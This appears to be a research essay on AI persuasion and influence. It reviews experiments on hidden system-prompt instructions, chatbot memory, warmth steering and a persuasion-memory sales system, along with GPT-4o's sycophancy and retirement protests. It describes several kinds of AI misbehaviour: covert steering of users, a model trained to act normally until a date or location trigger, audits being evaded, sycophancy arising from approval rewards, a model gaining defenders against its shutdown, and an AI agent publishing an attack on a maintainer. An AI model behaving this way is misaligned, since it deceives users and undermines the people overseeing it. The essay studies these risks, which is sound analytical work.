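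The average of three survey questions is more precise than the single question about a $1,500 payment, and it suggests a small real effect, but the number of votes remains uncertain. On that average, the covert effect was about a tenth of the overt one, and a tenth of 21 points is about 2 points, or a million votes. The experiment was too small to distinguish 1 point from 2, or either from zero. Reliably detecting a true effect of 1 point would take about 15 times as many participants. A chatbot's owner has that many users and could keep testing instructions on them until one worked, if it could find out what they believed.

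Even a precise estimate would need adjusting for a real campaign. The researchers argued against each person's existing view, whereas an owner would push everyone in the same direction. About 60% of the participants already supported basic income, so an owner who favoured it could win over only the other 40%. A 1-point shift among them would be 200,000 votes. The researchers also paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. However, the estimate already includes the 40% of users who never encountered the subject, so it needs no further reduction for low exposure.

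*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues more broadly that the striking results of persuasion studies have not carried over to the real world. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) also expects real influence to be harder to achieve than the studies suggest. However, a lack of known cases is weak evidence because successful attempts may stay hidden, as with covert influence operations. The eight-week experiment supports their view better because the researchers knew exactly who had received the instruction.

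### Voters who ask for advice

A hidden instruction has few chances to steer users when they talk about recipes and spreadsheets, but some users ask chatbots for help deciding how to vote. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, who spent hours going through every race on his ballot with ChatGPT. The chatbot told him it shouldn't tell him how to vote, then compared the candidates by criteria he chose. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Claude gave a liberal voter more direct advice. She asked how to help stop Spencer Pratt, a Republican candidate for mayor, and Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of another Democrat.

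Such requests are rare for most of the year. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that in one week of September 2026, about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. The second figure is rough, because 0.01% of a sample of 250,000 conversations is only about 25. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, which used data from April and May, found that only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, and that holding a primary election raised a state's share of political conversations by about 20%.

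The increase in November was far larger. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of US conversations with Claude on Election Day were about elections or voting, about ten times the September share. Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and ballot measures. Those contests get little news coverage, so voters have less to check an answer against. When a user votes the same day, any effect of the answer has no time to fade.

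The eight-week experiment did not test this situation, because only 0.7% of the conversations on its platform concerned the midterms and the hidden instruction was about something else. Velez and colleagues point out that people who raise politics with a chatbot tend to be politically engaged and hard to persuade. That is a good reason to expect small effects in a race for governor or senator, but a weaker one in a race for county judge, where even an engaged voter may know nothing about the candidates.

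Voters also seem inclined to trust a chatbot that presents itself as neutral. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas before the 2024 election. Those who used the guide rated its information as trustworthy and unbiased, and reported stronger intentions to vote. Their trust may have been justified, since the guide was designed to be nonpartisan, but voters might also trust a biased guide that presented itself the same way.

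Ordinary chatbots already make many mistakes about elections. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that when the company Forum AI asked four leading chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), published the day before the midterms, reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. Accidental errors may partly cancel out across millions of users, but they also make deliberate steering harder to detect, because anyone who spots a slanted answer has good reason to blame accidental error rather than the chatbot's owner.

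Even without a hidden instruction, a chatbot can influence voters by agreeing with them. Rafael Batista of Johns Hopkins University told NPR that a chatbot may select material that reinforces a user's existing leanings, leaving the user "more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world". This would push Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions, so it would affect an election result less than an owner's instruction to steer all users the same way. It could still make voters more confident in mistaken beliefs.

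### Stronger instructions and steered searches

A side experiment on the same platform provides the closest evidence on users who raise a subject themselves. In the third week, before the basic income test began, the researchers gave half the assistants a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health, and told the other half to present both sides. They then paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant.

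Views shifted by 0.17 SD, about five times as much as under the basic income instruction. The effect fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks, and after nine it was 0.03 SD and no longer statistically significant. The effect on one belief was more durable. For about eight weeks, people in the group that heard only the benefits remained less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful.

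This less restrained instruction told the assistant to keep quiet about harms, to encourage users to turn on web search, to phrase searches so that they would return favourable studies, and to cite those studies. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the choice of sources from the effect of the argument. The researchers also did not measure what participants later searched for or read on their own. They note that drawing on biased sources could produce larger effects than those of the basic income test. A voter who asks for links may well trust them more than a chatbot's opinion, and the chatbot's owner could bias the selection of links without any sentence in the answer being false.

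An owner could also make a chatbot raise a subject more often, argue at greater length, or favour one party on every issue. Velez and colleagues expect these tactics to be easier to detect. They generated forceful replies to the same messages that had led the assistant to mention basic income, and a model trained to predict users' preferences scored them 0.41 SD lower than the subtle replies. A company might avoid this problem by training a model to be persuasive instead of prompting it, but the experiment did not test that.

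### Employees and owners with access to the model

The Grok edit was crude and soon reversed, but it showed that one employee could change what a widely used chatbot told the public. The argument that insiders could tilt an election builds on this. Someone with enough access who wants a particular party to win, or an outsider who has bribed or threatened such a person, could alter the system prompt after the model's release, when most outside testing is over. They could also train the model to behave normally until a condition is met, such as a date in the last month before an election or a user's location in a closely fought state. The steering would need to sway only a few voters in the right places, and few countries would rerun an election because a chatbot was biased.

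This plan doesn't require the model to have long-horizon autonomy, but it does require secrecy. One person can edit a prompt in a few minutes, but companies can log the change, and users often manage to extract a chatbot's instructions. Training in a trigger leaves no text to find, but it takes more skill and probably more people, any of whom could report it.

Covert persuasion also has to appear in a chatbot's answers, so Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders put the same questions to chatbots repeatedly and watch for changes. In a similar study, MIT researchers put 12,000 questions to a dozen leading models almost daily from July 2024 until the November election, and found that the traits the models associated with each candidate shifted over time (Kulp, 2025). An audit like this could catch a bias that began on a certain date. It would be less likely to catch one that applied only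 to users in certain places, or to users whose stored preferences marked them as undecided, unless the auditors posed as those users.

Publishing system prompts, as xAI promised to do, makes an edit easier to spot if the published text is the one in use. It reveals nothing about training, and it does not stop a bad instruction from taking effect. In July 2025, xAI updated Grok's public instructions over a holiday weekend. Grok praised Hitler in replies that week, and xAI temporarily took it offline, according to PolitiFact. Even in May, when the replies were absurd enough for anyone to notice, they continued for hours, and an edit made on the morning of an election would only need to go unnoticed until the polls closed.

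## What memory adds: experiments over days and weeks

The hidden instructions in Grok and in the eight-week experiment applied to each conversation separately. Many chatbots also carry information about a user from one conversation to the next, so the user can resume last week's conversation even though the model never planned to continue it.

### How a chatbot remembers

A language model does not normally change as it talks to someone. To use a fact about a user, it needs that fact in its context, the text it processes before writing each reply. A memory feature adds such facts to the context. According to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, ChatGPT draws on details that a user has asked it to remember and on information from past chats. If someone once mentioned liking Thai food, ChatGPT may take that into account when they ask what to have for lunch.

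Since April 2025, ChatGPT has drawn on all of a user's past conversations unless the user opts out, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. Its older source of memory, a saved list, relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. OpenAI compared using the list to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. OpenAI warns users that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it.

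Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, published the full prompts of a simpler memory system, which works in four steps:

1. After each day's conversation, a language model receives the transcript and the summary of all earlier days.
2. It writes a new summary, with one part for facts about the user and another for a neutral account of what was said. The prompt asks for detail, such as "has fond childhood memories of eating fondue" instead of "likes fondue".
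3. Software places this summary in the chatbot's system prompt before the next conversation.
4. The system prompt tells the chatbot to use relevant details without revealing that it has a summary. If a user likes quiet places, it can suggest the library as a good, quiet spot to study.

None of these steps requires a model to plan beyond its next piece of writing. The summary records what a person has said, but not what anyone wants that person to do. To pursue an aim over several days, a chatbot also needs something like an instruction to work towards a particular request or a record of which appeals have failed. In the week-long romance-scam experiment, the daily agenda supplied the aim. Without it, the agent could still have asked about a participant's week, but nothing would have prompted it to mention an app.

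### Five days of relationship advice

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested what memory does without such an agenda. They analysed data from 992 people who discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. Each day had its own topic, such as setting boundaries or preparing for a difficult conversation. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a chatbot with no memory, one with summaries of their earlier sessions, or one with a profile based on a long survey they had filled in beforehand about their personality, values, work and hobbies.

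Participants rated the chatbot with memory 0.67 SD more personalised than the one without, and the chatbot with the survey profile 0.79 SD more personalised. But memory changed few of the other results. These are in points on rating scales, except for disclosures, which are counted.

| Outcome | Trend over the five days | Memory compared with no memory |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | Up 0.15 per session | No detectable difference |
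| Self-rated depth and intimacy of the conversation | Up 0.11 per session | No detectable difference |
| Personal disclosures counted in the transcripts | Up 0.16 per session | Rose by a further 0.10 per session |
| Willingness to take the chatbot's advice | Up 0.08 per session | 0.34 lower after the first session, then a similar rise |
| Belief that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable | Up 0.17 from start to finish | 0.22 lower at the end |

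Averaged over the five sessions, the memory group felt only 0.025 points closer to the chatbot than the group without memory, about a sixth of the increase that came with each additional session. Akbulut and colleagues attribute the growth in closeness to repeated exposure. That is the most likely explanation, but they did not randomise the number of sessions, and the daily change of topic may also have contributed.

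Memory may have led people to reveal more without noticing. The transcripts contained an average of 3.34 disclosures with memory and 3.04 without. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052), but disclosures also rose faster with memory, and this result was significant. The memory group did not rate its conversations as more intimate. The extra disclosure could matter for influence because each disclosure can go into the next summary and give a persuader more information to use. However, the analysis was exploratory and did not correct for the many outcomes tested.

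The results on advice give little reason to think that memory alone makes a chatbot more persuasive. The memory group was less willing to take advice after the first session, when the chatbot had nothing to remember, so memory cannot explain the gap. The instructions on how to personalise replies might, because the group without memory had a different prompt. In a separate task at the end, participants judged the AI's suggestions for unusual uses of a household object. The memory group accepted more of the plausible suggestions (p = 0.027) but no more of the impossible ones.

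The experiment may also have made people less comfortable with human advisers. Afterwards, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. Akbulut and colleagues report that comfort with human advisers fell in the group without memory as well as the group with it, but not in the survey group. They suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine and so is harder to substitute for a friend.

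### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found that a chatbot's friendly manner had a larger effect than its memory. Their four-week trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, who talked to a chatbot for 5–10 minutes every weekday. The researchers randomly varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship, whether it had memory, and whether participants discussed their personal lives or British policy.

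To control the chatbot's warmth, the researchers used a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts a model's internal activity in a chosen direction:

h′ = h + λv

Here h is the activity at one layer of the model, v is the direction associated with seeking a relationship, and λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the chatbot was at its warmest, expressing emotions and claiming experiences of its own. At λ = −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved normally. The vector, unlike a written instruction, keeps working when a user asks the chatbot to change its style.

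Compared with the colder versions, the warmer ones raised participants' sadness at the end of each week's conversations by 6 points on a 0–100 scale, and their sense of being understood by 10. They also moved people 14 points towards seeing the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool. Attachment peaked at a moderate dose of 0.5, because the warmest version put some people off. People rated the warmer chatbots 11 points more engaging in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth.

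Memory had no detectable effect on most outcomes, including how much people liked the chatbot and their emotional health. It moved people 3 points towards seeing the chatbot as a friend and raised their impression that AI seems conscious by 4.5 points. Yet people noticed the memory. When asked whether the AI remembered earlier conversations, those with memory averaged 83.6 out of 100, and those without it averaged 33.0. Even without memory, people rated a warm chatbot 13 points more personalised than a cold one, so a warm manner can give some of the impression of being remembered.

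The change in beliefs about AI consciousness is the trial's clearest evidence that repeated conversation can alter a person's view of the world. After four weeks, people who had used the warmer versions scored 5 points higher on believing that AI really is conscious. In a separate study of 1,506 people who had a single session, Kirk and colleagues found no such difference a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so this comparison is weaker than those within each study.

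OpenAI and MIT ran another four-week trial, which did not vary memory. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the study.

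Heavier users ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, and they socialised less. The link was modest. Each additional standard deviation of daily use was associated with a rise of 0.10 on a five-point scale of dependence. People also chose how long to talk, so the heaviest users may have become lonelier or more dependent for other reasons. At average levels of use, voice users were slightly less dependent than text users. Because every group used a chatbot, the trial cannot show whether using one made people lonelier overall.

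### Attachment and changed beliefs

All three trials measured attachment more thoroughly than they measured changes in belief.

| Trial | What the researchers varied | Attachment and related outcomes | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues: 992 people, five days | Memory or a survey profile | Closeness, disclosure | What is acceptable to seek from chatbots |
| Kirk and colleagues: 2,028 people, four weeks | Warmth, memory and topic | Sadness at parting, reliance, wish for future AI companionship | Whether AI is conscious |
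| Fang and colleagues: 981 people, four weeks | Text or voice, and topic | Emotional dependence, problematic use | None among the main outcomes |

The beliefs in the last column are all about AI. Someone can become fond of a chatbot without adopting its opinion on taxes or vaccines, so a rise in closeness is not evidence of persuasion. Closeness may create an opportunity for persuasion, because attached users may return more often and reveal more, but the trials do not show that it changed anyone's political or medical views.

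In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) asked people about such views directly. They collected 3,080 persuasive conversations between 770 Italian adults and four AI models. Over four weekly sessions, participants discussed climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation, and after each session they reported whether their opinion had changed. Researchers can use the dataset to follow opinions over a month, but the study was designed to compare models and topics, so it provides little evidence about what memory contributes.

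### MERIT: a record of what persuades each person

The summaries in these trials held facts about the user. Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT*, built a memory for persuasion itself, using the sale of motor insurance as their example. For each customer, MERIT stores four kinds of information:

- a summary of each past conversation, with its outcome;
- estimates of the customer's trust, sensitivity to price and readiness to buy;
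- a score for each persuasive strategy, such as appealing to logic or to emotion;
- a history of discounts requested and offered.

The strategy scores follow a simple rule:

new score = old score + learning rate × step

The step depends on how ready the customer has seemed to buy over the last few turns. If the customer has been moving towards a purchase, the strategy just used gets a higher score.

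For each turn in the earlier conversations, MERIT also generates three possible replies. A second model, GPT-5, picks the most persuasive and explains why it should work on this customer. MERIT stores these explanations. When the customer comes back, it retrieves the eight most relevant ones and adds them to the prompt along with the other memories. The model that writes to the customer needs no retraining.

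Kirti and colleagues created 60 simulated customers, each with at least one renewal conversation a year for over ten simulated years, during which they might marry, crash the car or lose a job. The AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro produced most of the customers' lines, and people wrote the rest. Gemini also scored the sales replies for persuasive appeal from 1 to 5, so it was judging what would appeal to customers it had helped to simulate.

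| System | Score with a small model (Qwen 2.5 3B) | Score with a stronger model (GLM-5.1) |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 3.25 | 3.52 |
| Running summary of past conversations | 2.93 | 4.68 |
| MERIT | 4.10 | 4.74 |
| MERIT without its library of reasons | 2.56 | Not reported |

With the small model, MERIT did much better than a running summary. Three human annotators also judged that it did more to advance the sale in 51 of 75 comparisons and less in 15. But with the stronger model, its lead in Gemini's scores shrank to 0.06 points, so an ordinary summary may be enough for a capable model to work out how to approach someone.

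Kirti and colleagues conclude that the library matters as much as the memory, because the score fell sharply without the library. This test is poor evidence of how much the library itself adds, because the reduced system also scored well below the same small model with no memory at all. Removing one helpful component should not normally make a system score lower than it would with none of them, so the test may have disrupted the prompt in some other way.

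Despite these weaknesses, MERIT shows how memory can take over part of the planning in a campaign. A human sales manager would notice which approaches fail with a customer and change them. MERIT does this with stored scores and explanations. People still choose the aim and the customers, and the renewal date determines much of the timing. The model writing the replies can be far too weak for long-horizon autonomy. A defender of the coupling claim could reasonably answer that developers should test the whole system, including GPT-5 and ten years of records, but a developer who tests a model before release cannot know what memory a customer will later attach to it.

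*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested a related design meant to support real people. It gave 19 participants a companion that remembered their corrections and how its earlier guidance had turned out. Over 14 days and 1,093 sessions, participants rated the guidance as increasingly helpful, but they also encountered forgotten corrections and repetitive advice, problems that may matter less with a simulated customer. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much the memory helped.

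### Memory combined with an instruction to persuade

None of these results shows whether memory makes a persuasive chatbot more effective with real people. To test that, researchers would need to give two groups chatbots with the same persuasive instruction, add memory for only one group, and compare how much each group's views change. In the romance-scam experiment, every participant's AI partner had both memory and an aim, so memory's contribution remains unknown. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* did not randomise memory either.

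Kirk and colleagues came closest to the missing comparison. In their policy conversations, the chatbot argued for each proposal, and the researchers recorded participants' support before and after. Half the participants had a chatbot with memory. The researchers also ran weekly tasks in which participants discussed moral dilemmas and whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. They left the results on influence for a separate paper. Even those results would not fully settle the question, because participants chose from 25 policy topics, whereas someone running a campaign would pursue the same aim each time.

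Research on other kinds of personalisation has had mixed results. Akbulut and colleagues report that Hackenburg and colleagues' large experiments found only a small effect from tailoring arguments to a person's demographics or initial views, while Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that messages matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more influential. Neither finding covers a chatbot that has talked to someone for months and has a record of which of its earlier arguments failed.

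The trials also could not measure how much memory brings people back, which may be its largest contribution to influence. Akbulut and colleagues paid participants $20 an hour and Kirk and colleagues paid £12, with bonuses for completing the sessions, so people had a reason to return whether or not the chatbot remembered them. Outside an experiment, a user who has to explain their life again every evening may stop using the chatbot. If closeness grows mainly with repeated conversations, memory could still matter a great deal by leading to more of them, even if it adds little to each one.

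## GPT-4o: influence from product design without a plan

In 2025 and 2026, thousands of people campaigned to keep GPT-4o. OpenAI released the model on 13 May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Some users came to treat it as a friend, which did not require the model to plan or have an aim of its own.

### From wider memory to retirement

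OpenAI released ChatGPT's wider memory to Plus and Pro subscribers on 10 April 2025, and a lighter version to free users from 3 June.

Two weeks after the first change, on 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered people and agreed with them to please them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, none of which the company had intended. By Sunday 27 April staff could see the problem, and they changed the system prompt that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

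OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. The software developer Simon Willison noted on his blog that there was no transition period and that old GPT-4o chats would now open in GPT-5. Users posted petitions and testimonials within hours. One student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend", as Lai (2026) recounts in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*.

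Altman relented the next day and promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. He admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*. On 12 August he said that all paying users had the model again and would get "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it.

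OpenAI ended up giving about two weeks' notice. On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and it did (OpenAI, 2026). Business and education customers could use the model inside custom chatbots until 3 April, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI gave as its reason that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This figure probably understates the model's popularity, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers, and the 0.1% seems to be a share of all users.

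The second round of protest was larger than the first. TechRadar's *'I'm grieving'* reported almost 21,000 signatures on a petition to bring the model back. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust", but this time OpenAI did not reverse it.

### How user approval selects a model's behaviour

OpenAI's account of the April update explains how a chatbot can become a flatterer without anyone asking for one.

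1. During training, the model writes replies to a prompt, and several reward signals score them. The signals cover whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, among other things.
2. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.
3. OpenAI gives the new version to a small number of users. It looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two replies they prefer, and how they use the product.
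4. Staff decide whether to release the version, partly on those results.
5. Everyone starts using it, and their ratings can feed into the next round of training.

The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A simplified formula shows how that can happen:

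total score = w × primary signal + (1 − w) × user approval

Suppose someone asks about a bad business idea. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal's weight, w, is 0.8, the candid reply scores higher overall, by 0.74 to 0.66. If w falls to 0.6, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published its weights, but a moderate change in weighting can reverse which reply training favours. This can happen without the model wanting approval, just as a breeder can get friendlier dogs by keeping the friendliest puppies.

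User approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. The automated evaluations looked good, and users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the release process included no specific test for sycophancy, and a test of long-horizon autonomy would not have detected it. OpenAI sided with the users and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Users give a thumbs-up based on how a reply feels when they read it, before they can see how its advice works out.

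With memory and daily use, a chatbot can then repeat its sycophancy. If it calls a user's theory of physics brilliant on Monday, the user can return on Tuesday with the theory already in its memory. OpenAI found that memory made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it increased sycophancy broadly. This is consistent with the trials of memory and attachment, in which memory by itself changed little.

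A chatbot that agrees with everybody will not change the outcome of an election, because its effects on opposing voters cancel out. But flattery can push nearly all users in the same direction by making them fonder of the product, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025.

The flattering update cannot explain the protests, though. It was in full use for only a few days, and the people who protested in August missed a version that did not include it. User approval had some influence on the other versions too, since OpenAI described user ratings as a normal part of training its models. Between May 2024 and May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o that focused on personality and helpfulness. Selecting for approval therefore probably contributed to the model's charm, but nobody has published a measurement of how much. Some people may have liked GPT-4o just because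 it was good at what they used it for.

### How many users show signs of distress

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated the shares of users who show signs of serious trouble when they use ChatGPT. The table below lists these shares, and its fourth column applies them to the 500 million weekly users of April 2025. The true numbers were probably higher because ChatGPT was still growing.

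| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People, at 500 million users | Fewer undesired replies from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 750,000 | 42% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 350,000 | 39% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including less explicit signs of suicidal thoughts | 750,000 | 52% |

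The same person can appear in more than one row. OpenAI also warned that such rare conversations are hard to count. If a detector wrongly flagged one healthy user in 1,000 for psychosis or mania, the false alarms alone would exceed the reported 0.07%. The detector could also miss people who never mention their symptoms.

These shares do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Some people in any large population are manic or suicidal, and they may turn to a chatbot because they are already ill. The chatbot might help them, make them worse or make no difference. To find out, researchers would need to compare ChatGPT users with similar people who did not use it or who used a different model. The shares also describe October 2025, when GPT-5 was the default, so they do not measure distress among GPT-4o's users. OpenAI does not appear to have published newer figures.

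The last column bears more directly on GPT-4o. Clinicians compared replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 in difficult conversations and found 39–52% fewer undesired replies from GPT-5. This is decent evidence that a developer's choices affect how a chatbot treats vulnerable people. But OpenAI chose conversations where its models tended to fail, and it wrote the guidelines that defined a good reply. Clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, and the comparison did not track what happened to any users.

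Continuity between conversations can also protect people. In May 2026, OpenAI described "safety summaries", which carry signs of risk from one conversation to another so that ChatGPT can recognise a danger that becomes clear only over time. The summaries cover self-harm and harm to others.

### What the lawsuits allege

Several lawsuits make the causal claim that OpenAI's estimates cannot support. MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that two advocacy groups, the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center, filed seven suits in California courts alleging wrongful death, assisted suicide, negligence and product defects.

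Florida was the first US state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, accuses OpenAI and Altman of marketing ChatGPT aggressively while suppressing internal warnings about its safety, Fortune (2026) reported.

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October, each suing in its own courts. They allege that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that people would trust it, and that it then abused this trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) adds that the states accuse the company of simulating compassion to keep people talking longer. They want damages, civil penalties and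 court orders to change how ChatGPT works.

The states' reported allegations concern the chatbot's manner more than its memory. Arizona's comes closest to memory, alleging that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities (Levy 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). In later conversations, a chatbot with memory could use what a teenager had disclosed, without the parents knowing.

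OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that it wants rules for the whole industry instead of one company. It also said that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, building skills or productivity. These figures are a fair answer to the claim that ChatGPT harms teenagers in general, but they do little to rebut lawsuits about the heaviest and most vulnerable users, who hardly affect the overall figures.

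None of this is proof, and the state suits may never prove causation. They rely on consumer protection laws, so much of the argument will be about whether OpenAI misled people about safety. The wrongful-death suits should test more directly whether conversations with a chatbot led to a death. Even if the families win, the deaths would be separate events, and OpenAI's 2026 definition of severe harm requires more than 50 deaths in a single incident.

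The states and OpenAI also disagree about intent, though in both accounts the model itself planned nothing. OpenAI describes the flattery of April 2025 as a mistake, while the states describe agreeableness as a way to win trust and increase use. If the states are right, people at OpenAI did some of the planning, as in deliberate steering by a company, but they wanted to increase use, not to cause the harm that allegedly followed.

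### Defenders of a model that never asked for them

The campaigns to keep GPT-4o can be seen as a warning. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's argument that users' attachment is itself a safety concern, because a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead them to oppose its retirement. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon was harsher in November 2025: "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon." If a model attracts enough defenders to delay its developer's plan to replace it, it has gained some protection from being switched off without seeking it.

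The campaigners resisted more than GPT-4o's retirement. OpenAI explained that from September 2025, ChatGPT could move a sensitive conversation to a model that followed safety guidelines more consistently, whichever model the user had picked. Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from 6,270 accounts and found that about 21% of those with an explicit demand opposed this kind of intervention in the model's behaviour. The petition *Save GPT-4o* (2026) asked OpenAI to open-source the model, which would have let anyone run a copy that OpenAI could not correct or withdraw. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were already building their own versions.

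But people also defend products that have no influence over anybody's opinions. Coca-Cola brought back its old recipe in 1985 after a similar outcry. Much of the #keep4o protest was about how a company treated its customers. Lai studied 1,482 posts from the first nine days and found signs of emotional attachment in about 27%, and of dependence on the model for work in about 13%. Among posts that described the change as forced on users, 52% appealed to rights or fair treatment, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. The 52% comes from only 31 posts, so it is only suggestive.

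The reasons were similarly mixed in Wu's larger sample. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, 31% the model's style and quality, and 29% users' rights. Only 11% cited personalised help, memory or a shared history, which is further evidence that memory was a smaller part of the appeal than the model's manner. These shares are approximate, because an AI model sorted the posts and Wu has checked only part of its work. The average account posted about ten times, so a fairly small group of committed people wrote many of the posts.

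Ordinary attachment explains most of this evidence. GPT-4o's defenders shared no cause beyond the model and how OpenAI treated them, and there is no sign that the model steered them towards anything else. Neither study looked at what GPT-4o wrote to them before they protested, so it may have encouraged some of them to defend it. Their power was also limited. They won in August 2025, when OpenAI had given no warning, but lost six months later, when it had replacements ready.

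Ordinary attachment could still be dangerous if people felt it for a more dangerous model. Users judge a chatbot by how it treats them, and they have little way of knowing whether it would help someone else build a weapon. A company that discovered such a problem might wait too long to withdraw the model, because doing so would bring the same protests and loss of paying customers. GPT-4o is weak evidence of what would happen in that case, because OpenAI had no emergency to explain to its users.

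The campaign changed later models. OpenAI wrote that feedback from people who missed GPT-4o had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which have improved personalities and let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT is. This is the same selection by user approval, but applied to whole models instead of single replies. It won't necessarily bring back the old problems, because a chatbot can be warm without agreeing to everything, and OpenAI now tests for sycophancy and emotional reliance before releasing a model.

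## Campaigns planned by the AI itself

People campaigned for GPT-4o without the model planning anything. An AI that plans could do several things that none of the systems described so far could do alone.

An AI that plans its own campaign could choose its targets and adapt its plan to each of them, which a romance-scam script cannot do. It could also drop an argument that was not working, whereas the assistant in the eight-week experiment followed the same hidden instruction whether or not anyone's views changed. It could run hundreds of accounts that support one another, without staff who might quit and talk to a journalist. It could also act when no person shares its aim, but it would then have to do the planning itself, because it would have no manager to write its script and no company to bring it an audience.

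The coupling claim is strongest in that last case. It is less clear how well AIs can plan a campaign, or how much planning one requires.

### An agent's attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* is the target's account of an incident he considers the first of its kind. Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected a small speed improvement from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act online through its own accounts. Matplotlib requires a person to take part in new contributions, and Shambaugh had reserved this task for beginners to learn on.

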